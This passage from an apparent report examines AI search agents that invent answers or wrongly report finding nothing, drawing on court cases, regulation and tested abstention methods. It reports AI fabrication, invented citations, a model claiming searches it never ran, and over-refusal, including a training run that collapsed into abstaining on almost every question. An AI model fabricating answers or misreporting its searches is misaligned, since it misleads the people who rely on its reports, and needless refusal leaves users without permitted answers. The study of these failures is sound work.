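Each of these absences has legal consequences. If no clause limits the supplier's liability, the supplier owes whatever general contract law requires, which may be the whole loss. Under EU data protection law, a company that relies on a customer's consent must be able to prove it, so without a record it generally can't use the data on that basis. These hypothetical cases show that an agent can do harm by inventing an answer or by wrongly reporting that it found nothing.

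| Question | Harm from an invented answer | Harm from a false "nothing found" |
|---|---|---|
| Does any clause limit the supplier's liability? | The company believes in a €1 million cap and settles a €5 million claim for too little | The company sues for €5 million and discovers a €1 million cap in an annex |
| Does any policy cover this data transfer? | An employee sends the data without permission | The company delays a transfer that it had already approved |
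| Did this customer consent? | The company uses data it has no right to use | The company stops using data it may lawfully use |
| How long must the Polish office keep audit files? | The office destroys files after ten years when the law requires longer | The office assumes that no rule exists and destroys the files now |

An invented permission is usually more dangerous than an invented obligation, which may only waste money. But an invented obligation can also lead a company to break the law. For example, if an agent invents a rule that audit files must be kept longer than necessary, and the files contain personal data, following the rule can breach EU data protection rules.

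How firmly an agent can report an absence depends on where it looked. It can read an 80-page contract in full, and many contracts state that the signed document is the entire agreement. If the agent finds no clause limiting liability and has checked for later amendments, it has good grounds for reporting that there is none. A consent register is also meant to be complete, unlike a shared drive of policies.

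### A company pays for its chatbot's answer

A small-claims decision from British Columbia involved an unsupported answer and missing documents. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

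In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the right information on the page the chatbot linked to. Rivers rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another.

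Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but that defence failed because the airline never supplied those terms. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight. A company could lose a case in the same way if its agent wrongly reports that a relevant document does not exist.

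The decision is weaker evidence about AI agents. Air Canada did not describe the chatbot's technology, and the conversation took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The chatbot also contradicted a rule on the airline's own website, whereas an agent that fails to abstain answers a question that the documents do not answer. When an agent misleads an employee instead of a customer, the company usually bears the loss itself, and there is no public ruling.

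### Court cases over invented authorities

Most court cases about AI errors concern invented authorities, meaning court decisions or other legal sources that do not exist or do not contain the quoted words. Where the tool is known, it is often a general chatbot, so the cases are only indirect evidence about enterprise agents. They still show how courts respond when someone relies on an unsupported statement.

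Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, describes a claim for emergency housing in which a trainee barrister cited five cases that do not exist. One had the citation number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the law "requires" a council to house people while it reviews their case, when the statute only permits it to. When the council's solicitors could not find the five cases, the barrister's side first dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

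A judge had earlier ordered the barrister and the law centre that hired her to pay the council £2,000 each. She denied using AI for her research but later accepted that she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in web search results. The High Court considered her case together with a solicitor's from another matter. It decided that neither lawyer should face contempt proceedings, according to the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025).

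Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such cases. It had 2,334 entries when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that an entry normally requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. He includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and doesn't try to count every false citation. A separate UK list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

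The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, "all things considered". But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees only the cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it. Court filings could also cite fewer invented cases while misusing as many real ones as before.

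Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the list's 1,492 US entries in October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries named an AI tool. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Because most entries name no tool, they can't show whether general-purpose tools or legal products cause more errors.

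Most of the recorded payments are small. Among 158 of the lawyers' entries that gave a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38. These amounts mix penalties with the other side's legal fees and leave out wasted work, delays and lost clients.

### Cases closer to document search

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer was appealing a client's drug trafficking sentence in the Sixth Circuit. A member of his staff uploaded the relevant lower court papers to Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialised legal tool, which drafted a brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges grew suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

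The brief cited real authorities but attributed three invented quotations to them. It also misrepresented two decisions. According to the brief, the court in one had reversed a longer sentence, but the court had upheld that sentence. In the other, the court had ruled for the defendant, but only on how to count the participants in a crime, which was irrelevant to this appeal.

The judges searched for relevant authority with wording similar to the false quotations and found none. If none exists, CoCounsel should have reported that it had no support for the point. The opinion doesn't show what the tool retrieved or what instructions it was given, so the cause could have been a failed search, a misreading or invention. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly.

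The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The judges said that citing real authorities did not excuse him, because the quotations were false and the arguments misleading.

Briefs in other appeals have contained similar errors. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes briefs that attributed a quotation about frivolous lawsuits to a real decision, which was about lawyers' fees and did not contain the quotation. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit (2026) addressed a brief with quotations and assertions that the cited cases did not support. According to Vaquill, the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, but the court did not determine which source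 had produced the errors. The court fined her $2,500.

#### Removing the citation but keeping the claim

Lawyers sometimes correct the citation and leave the unsupported claim in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations. The corrected brief no longer had quotation marks around the invented quotations but still misdescribed the cases. In an Oregon case that Vaquill reports, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them, which the court called a cover-up. A company could make the same mistake by removing the German citation from the Polish answer and keeping "ten years".

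An invented answer can also end up in the documents that later searches use. In 2023 a New York judge attached to his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* a case that ChatGPT had invented. UNC Law Library reports that both Westlaw and Lexis imported the full text of the fake case and added links to its citations. They removed it within days. At a company, an employee might save a memo that gives "ten years" as the Polish retention period. The next time someone asks, the agent could cite the memo, and its answer would be grounded in a document but no more reliable.

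#### Deloitte's refund

In Australia, invented material in a report led to a partial refund outside court. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) had hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind automatic welfare penalties. The published report cited two books and an article that do not exist, gave a false title for another article and, according to Fortune (2025), included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department demanded back the last instalment, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive confirms the refund and reports a contract value of about A$440,000, so Deloitte returned roughly 22%.

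In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte said staff had given two AI tools, ChatGPT and Deloitte's own MyAssist, the complete list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the correct style. Staff had also asked the tools to shorten a prepared summary of a court case. Staff had then checked the output but missed some of the errors.

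This case resembles document search because the tools had material to work from. A tool that can't complete a citation from the source list should leave it incomplete and report what is missing. But the letter does not include the prompts or outputs, so it is unclear which gaps the tools filled. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

### Duties that make unsupported answers costly

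#### Lawyers

US lawyers have long had a duty of candour towards courts and a duty of competence, which includes understanding the technology they use. The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). According to Vaquill's quotations from the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI use. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

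Courts have since made the duty to check more explicit. The Sixth Circuit held in *Farris* that lawyers must verify citations whatever tool they use, including products from trusted legal publishers. The court cited the Stanford study of legal research tools. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a rule on certifying AI use.

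In England, Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on a colleague's AI research. Courts can order a lawyer to pay the other side's costs or refer the lawyer to a regulator. Knowingly submitting false material can be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison.

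#### Financial firms

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to generative AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024) that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. A firm must therefore supervise its AI tools and is responsible for a misleading message to a customer whether a person or a program wrote it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI, and neither regulator set a limit on how often an AI tool may invent answers.

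#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets specific duties on accuracy and records only for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months.

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education, credit and the courts. Most internal document-search agents fall outside these areas. An agent that answers questions about holiday policy is not high-risk, but one that helps decide who gets promoted may be. The courts category covers systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not a law firm's own research tool.

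These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026, but it does not concern accuracy. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

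Even where it applies, the Act does not set a minimum rate of abstention. A provider could state a high accuracy figure based only on questions the documents can answer. The Act also does not specify that a document-search agent's logs must include the passages it retrieved. An investigator would need those passages to check whether the agent had any support for its answer.

### When the agent should answer

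The more a wrong answer costs, the surer an agent should be before it answers. Air Canada had to pay C$812 over its chatbot's wrong answer. If a correct answer would have saved the airline a C$16 phone call, the wrong one cost about 50 times what a right one was worth. By the threshold formula from the discussion of scoring, the agent should then answer only if its chance of being right is at least 50/51, or about 98%.

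If a correct answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost 50, 95% confidence would not be enough to justify answering. Out of 100 such answers, 95 would be correct and 5 wrong, for a total of −155 points. At 99% confidence, the total would be +49.

Current products are close to this threshold on easy questions. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test of three commercial products, 97% to 98% of the answers given were correct. With a penalty of 50, the best product would have roughly broken even and the other two would have lost points. But these figures are averages, and an agent that could tell which of its answers were 99.9% likely to be correct and which were only 60% likely would do much better by giving only the more reliable ones.

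A company also needs evidence that the agent's confidence is accurate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of its answers are wrong, reviewers who can recognise every error would have to check 149 randomly chosen answers and find no errors.

### The case against strict abstention

A strict agent also refuses questions it could have answered. In the earlier checking example, the company's agent answers 900 questions correctly and invents answers to 30. Suppose a stricter setting prevents all 30 invented answers but also makes the agent refuse 270 of the 900 questions it had answered correctly. That is 30%, the low end of what Munin, the cautious research assistant, refused without internet access. The company loses nine correct answers for each invented one it prevents, so the stricter setting helps only if an invented answer does more than nine times as much harm as a correct answer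 does good.

If a fabrication does 50 times as much harm as a lost answer, the stricter setting is still much better, as long as a refusal does no harm beyond losing the answer. But in compliance work, someone may act on a false "nothing found". For example, if an agent misses a clause that requires notice by 30 September, the company may be tied to an unwanted contract for another year. If about one in 11 of the 270 false refusals did as much harm as a fabrication, the stricter setting would no longer be better.

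The answer threshold can include this cost. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposed answer is right, and *m* the expected extra loss if the agent withholds a right answer. Answering is worth *p* − 50(1 − *p*) on average, while abstaining is worth −*mp*. The agent should therefore answer if

*p* ≥ 50/(51 + *m*)

| Expected extra loss from withholding a right answer (*m*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is at least |
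|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 50% |

When both errors do as much harm as in the last row, the company should have a person look into the question, rather than let the agent give legal advice that is as likely to be wrong as right. The wording of the refusal also affects *m*. An employee who reads "there is no notice deadline" will probably stop looking. One who reads "I found no notice deadline in the main contract, but I could not open the annexes" knows where to look next, so the refusal does less harm.

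If a company's own agent keeps refusing to answer, staff may also turn to tools that the company has not approved. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work. A public chatbot would have to answer without access to the company's files. An employee might also paste confidential documents into it, which official guidance for English judges warns against.

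Refusals may drive people to such tools, but the court cases and the Deloitte letters do not show how often this happens. The letters do make clear that approving one tool does not stop people from using others. The Australian department had agreed to one AI tool for analysing computer code, but Deloitte's team used different tools for the citations and, contrary to the firm's policy, did not tell the client.

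## Remedies that have been tested

Every remedy for fabrication also makes an agent refuse some questions it could have answered, and these refusals matter as much as the fabrications the remedy prevents. Developers can run a checker on the finished answer, but they can also intervene before the model answers, during training, or in how the agent words its reply.

### Checking the passages and the model's confidence

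The most direct remedy is to label the retrieved passages as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and to refuse to answer when they are insufficient. Joren and colleagues tested FLAMe, a labelling model that is cheaper to run than Gemini 1.5 Pro, on their 115 difficult examples. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 19% of the insufficient passage sets as sufficient and about 6% of the sufficient ones as insufficient.

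They decided against refusing on this label alone, because models can often answer correctly even when the passages are insufficient. Their alternative, selective generation, combines the label with the model's own confidence:

1. The model answers the question and estimates the probability *c* that its answer is right. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and had the model judge their correctness five times.
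2. FLAMe reads the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens. The label *s* is 1 if any chunk is sufficient and 0 otherwise.
3. A logistic regression turns both signals into one score, 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bc* + *ds*)). It learns the weights *a*, *b* and *d* from questions whose answers the researchers know.
4. The system gives the answer only if the score exceeds a threshold. To answer 70% of questions, a company would choose the threshold that 70% of its past questions would pass.

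Adding the sufficiency label raised the share of answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points over confidence alone, with the same share of questions answered. The gain exceeded 10 points for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step Wikipedia questions, when the system answered only the questions it scored highest. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the same questions. On a harder set, where Gemma got 18% of questions right overall, the label did not improve accuracy.

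The label helps the system choose better which questions to refuse, but a system that answers 70% of questions still refuses some it would have answered correctly. Step 2 can also cause false refusals when an answer combines facts from two chunks, because neither chunk is sufficient by itself.

A company may do better with a simple rule that Joren and colleagues decided against, which is to abstain whenever the retrieved documents don't contain enough information to answer. They decided against it because it discards correct answers from the model's memory, but a model has almost no memory of a company's private files. This is an inference, since they tested only public questions.

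### Predicting a failed search from its scores

Labelling passages requires another model to read them. Another method needs much less computation because it uses only the scores that the retriever has already calculated. Suppose a successful search scores the Polish schedule highest at 0.85 and the 25th passage at 0.60, a gap of 0.25. A failed search might score the German schedule highest, also at 0.85, followed by many similar documents, with the 25th at 0.81, a gap of only 0.04.

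Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, compared these two signals across 11 retrievers and 28 datasets. They used AUC to measure how well each signal separated successful searches from failed ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On questions that require logical reasoning, the top score had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.61, while the gap had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65. Other measures of the spread of scores did about as well as the gap.

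This casts doubt on the common design of abstaining when similarity scores are low. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax assistant that abstains mostly for this reason. Such a rule can catch questions on subjects the documents don't cover, but a passage that is on topic and lacks the answer usually has a high score.

Holdcroft and colleagues also had a language model answer 1,384 reasoning questions from the top five passages. They then calculated how accurate the model would have been if it had answered only the questions with the best scores.

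| Share of questions answered | Correct, chosen by top score | Correct, chosen by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

When the system answers only the half of the questions with the largest score gaps, wrong answers fall from 36.5 to 15.6 per 100 questions, but correct answers also fall from 63.5 to 34.4. Refusing half of the questions at random would have removed about 18 wrong answers, only about three fewer than refusing them by score gap.

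A trained predictor that uses more features can do better. In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) built one with 24 features, such as the question's length and how steeply the scores fall. They wanted a method for the Czech nuclear regulator, which cannot send its sensitive documents to outside AI services.

On 517 pages of the regulator's documents, the predictor separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.93. A local language model that read the retrieved pages reached 0.86, and the top score alone reached 0.49. The predictor took 2 milliseconds per question and the language model about 6 seconds.

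At a cut-off of 0.5, the predictor would have let through 12% of the unanswerable questions. Adding the language model's judgement as another feature reduced that share to 6% or 7%. The combined version let through 79% to 94% of the answerable questions, depending on their wording and the number of pages retrieved. The search had found a sufficient page for 77% to 88% of the answerable questions, which means many of the refusals among them were probably justified.

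Other companies may get worse results than these. GPT-4o wrote all the questions, and the unanswerable ones were about topics the documents did not cover at all. Such gaps are easier to detect than a missing Polish rule among similar schedules. On a larger benchmark, the predictor's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.71 when Veselý and colleagues tested it on a subject area they had left out of its training. A company would therefore need labelled questions about its own documents.

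Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, also found that the best signal depends on the dataset. Question length was the most useful signal on one set of multi-step questions, and the concentration of the first search's scores was the most useful on another. Bacellar's method reduced the rate of confident wrong answers on one set from 39.5% to 20.6%, but it answered only half of the questions.

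Score patterns can also miss a failed search. If the German schedule is the only retention schedule in the corpus, its score will stand out from those of all other passages, and the search will look successful.

### Four detectors inside a search agent

Chandradevan and colleagues tested detectors in a setting closer to the Polish example, with answers deleted from an index full of related passages. Whenever a detector classified a search as failed, the tool sent the agent a "nothing found" message instead of the passages. Some agents nearly always abstain when this message is reliable, so for them the benefit depends mainly on the detector's accuracy.

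The score-based predictor used 14 statistics of the keyword-search scores. A reranker reported a failure if the best passage scored too low. The researchers set these detectors to wrongly report a failure on at most 5% of answerable questions in a calibration set, and also tried the reranker with a 10% limit. The fourth detector, a strict judge, used Qwen3-8B to check each passage and remove any that could not support an answer. It reported a failure if none remained, and had no limit on false refusals.

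The table shows the results when Qwen3-8B was also the search agent. The first figure in each cell is for questions that people typed into Google, and the second is for questions that need two articles to answer.

| Detector | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions wrongly refused | Agent abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% |
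| Score-based predictor | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Strict judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |

The reranker with the 10% limit has the best balance in the table between catching unanswerable questions and avoiding false refusals. The judge caught another 10 to 15 percentage points of the unanswerable questions but roughly tripled the false refusals. The paper's text gives the judge's second false-refusal rate as 36%, but its detailed results give 34.3%.

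A "false refusal" here means that the detector wrongly blocked at least one search. The agent could then search again or answer anyway, so the judge lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of correct answers by only about one percentage point. Even without the judge, Qwen3-8B answered fewer than a third of the answerable questions correctly, so it had few correct answers to lose. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a more accurate agent, the judge blocked at least one search on 52% of the answerable two-article questions, and correct answers fell from 54% to 45%.

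The researchers set the limits on false refusals using Qwen3-8B's queries, and these limits also did not hold for Haiku 4.5. With Haiku, the score-based predictor wrongly blocked a search on 14% and 12% of answerable questions, though accuracy did not fall. Haiku searched four to six times per question, while Qwen3-8B searched little more than once, so the predictor had more chances to make a mistake with Haiku.

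None of the detectors raised the abstention rate of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 above 4%, because these models answered from memory even after a failed search. For such models, the surrounding software could withhold the answer instead of relying on the model to abstain.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods choose an abstention threshold that keeps errors below a stated rate. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) began with a calibration set of *n* questions whose answers they knew. The model answered each question several times, and its confidence score was the number of answers that agreed. For any threshold, one can then count the wrong answers, *k*, that the model would have given. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

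(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 199 calibration questions and a 5% limit, *k* can be at most 9, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 5%. The expected share of new questions that receive a wrong answer is then at most 5%.

The 5% limit on wrong answers applies to all questions, including those the agent refuses. An agent that answered 10 of 100 questions and got five wrong would meet the limit, although half of its answers were false. Checking whether repeated answers agree is also a poor way to detect errors caused by near-miss passages, because a model that reads the German schedule may answer "ten years" every time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method on questions without retrieved documents, where this problem does not arise.

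*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of errors among the answers the system gives. The model first answers from memory, and the system accepts that answer if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system retrieves passages, answers again, and abstains if the uncertainty is above a second threshold. Calibration tests many pairs of thresholds, keeps those that meet the error limit with high probability, and chooses the pair that lets the system answer the most questions.

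In the published figures for a small Llama model on trivia questions, tightening the limit from 15% to 11% reduced the share of questions answered from 77% to about 58%. The system lost about 430 correct answers and avoided about 150 wrong ones. The 11% limit is still far looser than the 2% that a costly compliance mistake might require. Answering from memory first also makes little sense for private documents, although a company could use the second threshold alone.

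#### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees assume that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. Jia and colleagues advise recalibrating when the questions, the documents or the model change substantially. A company's files change all the time, and employees may ask different questions after a reorganisation or a new law.

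In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails, using a related method that removes doubtful claims from an answer. Accuracy could fall below the promised level when a different model had written the calibration claims, especially on maths problems. It also fell when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Putting enough false claims in the calibration set restored the promised accuracy, but the method then left many more answers empty.

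A system can meet an error limit by refusing almost every question, because an empty answer contains no errors. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore require a minimum share of questions answered as well as a maximum error rate. When they calibrated their method on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and then applied it to questions about news stories, it could not certify any threshold. A company that sees this failure at least knows that it needs new calibration data.

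*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) sets a conformal threshold on retrieval scores so that the system keeps the right passages at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee limits how often the system discards the right passages, but it does not cover questions that the corpus cannot answer, because those questions have no right passages.

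A conformal guarantee also applies to the average and not to any single answer, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out. Suppose a company's agent is guaranteed an error rate of at most 5%. If 80% of employees' questions are about holidays and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, while 20% are about contracts and it gets 21% of them wrong, the overall error rate is 5%. The guarantee holds, but the agent is unreliable for the lawyers. The company would have to calibrate it separately on contract questions.

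### Training a search agent to abstain

Developers can also change the model itself. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the original answers. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still fabricated more often than they abstained.

Examples of abstention also had unpredictable effects in the search-agent experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In one version, they made 30% of the reinforcement-learning questions unanswerable. A model that went straight into this training abstained on 52% of test questions afterwards, and its correct answers fell from 47% to 31%. A model that learned from worked search examples before the same training abstained on only 2%.

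Even a small fixed reward for abstaining can make a model abstain almost every time. When a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.05, the model without worked examples learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. This probably happens because a model rarely finds the right answer early in training, so abstaining is the easiest way to get any reward, and the model stops searching before it has learned to search well.

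Their method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), gives a different reward for each question. Before this training, the researchers measure how often an ordinary search agent answers the question correctly. They call this success rate *p* and set a floor for it, such as 5%. The basic reward for abstaining is

1 − *p*^γ

where γ, the "courage" setting, lies between 0 and 1. A lower γ makes abstaining less rewarding. An attempt earns *p* on average, so the agent gains by abstaining when 1 − *p*^γ is larger than *p*.

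| Success rate (*p*), also the average reward for answering | Reward for abstaining, γ = 1 | Reward for abstaining, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (0.05) | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 20% (0.20) | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 50% (0.50) | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 80% (0.80) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Abstaining is the better choice when the success rate is below 50% if γ = 1, but only when it is below about 25% if γ = 0.2. The training software also compares the model's abstention rate on each batch of questions with the rate the formula predicts. It lowers the reward if the model abstains too often and raises it if the model abstains too rarely, which helps prevent a collapse.

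The best overall result came from a model that had first been given worked examples and used γ = 0.2. Its precision, the share of correct answers among those it gave, rose from 0.559 to 0.662, while its accuracy over all questions fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Per 100 questions, it gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and about 2 fewer correct ones. The fixed reward of 0.2 described earlier reduced wrong answers by roughly the same number, but reduced correct answers by about 6.

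This is a much better tradeoff than with the score gap, but the evidence comes from one small model answering questions about Wikipedia. The method also needs a success rate for every training question, which a company could measure only with a large set of questions whose answers it knows. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way could refuse more often on subjects that models handle badly, including those in less widely used languages. At a company with offices in several countries, some employees could get far more refusals than others.

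Training is also impossible for companies that use a closed model through an online service, so they depend on the model's developer to reward abstention. Chandradevan and colleagues note this barrier to training for both AWA-RL and KbSD, another method for teaching search agents the limits of their knowledge.

### What the reply should contain

An agent can also make a doubtful answer easier to check and a refusal more useful. The evidence for these changes is less direct than for the other remedies, and some are only sensible advice.

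#### Quoting the supporting sentence

Munin, the cautious research assistant, must find a supporting sentence before it accepts an answer. This rule is only one part of its software, so Munin's test results do not measure the effect of this rule alone.

Quoting also does not rule out near-miss errors, since most of the fabricated answers in Nandula's test on financial filings included a genuine quotation.

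It would therefore be sensible to quote a rule together with the words that show where and when it applies. In the Polish example, the reply would show "German office" next to "ten years", and the employee could see the mismatch without opening the document. This advice is based on how the errors occur, not on a trial.

#### Stating what the agent searched

In tests by Sethi and colleagues, requiring a model to state whether its retrieval had succeeded made it much more honest about failed tools. In Łajewska and Balog's experiment, truthful notes about weak sources also helped some readers. Neither result shows how employees respond to a list of the folders and search terms that an agent used.

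A list of what the agent searched would tell the employee what remains to be checked. For example, the agent might reply, "I found no retention period for the Polish office. I searched the policy folders you can open, but only in English." The software should write this statement from its search log, because a model can report searches it never ran, as Search-R1 did.

#### Passing the question to a person

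An agent that finds no answer could pass the question to a named person, such as the records manager, with the search log and the nearest documents. After a false refusal, the employee would still get an answer, but it would come later and take some of the named person's time. The case for this remedy is also based on reasoning, not on a trial.

The detectors' results allow a rough estimate of the workload if employees ask 1,000 questions, of which 100 have no answer in the documents, and the agent hands off every question its detector flags. The table averages the detectors' rates for Qwen3-8B over the two question sets.

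| Detector | Questions passed on | Of these, answerable from the documents | Unanswerable questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based predictor | 83 | 56 | 73 |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 79 | 46 | 67 |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 142 | 88 | 46 |
| Strict judge | 348 | 282 | 34 |

At ten minutes per question, the judge would create 58 hours of work, compared with about 24 for the reranker with the 10% limit. The judge would catch 12 more unanswerable questions for the extra 34 hours, or nearly three hours for each. That may be worthwhile for questions about contract deadlines but not about the canteen, so a company could use the judge only for subjects where a mistake is expensive.

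The records manager's answers could also reduce future refusals. If nobody has written down a Polish retention rule, the manager can establish one and add it to the corpus with a date and the name of the person responsible. The next employee who asks would then get a grounded answer.
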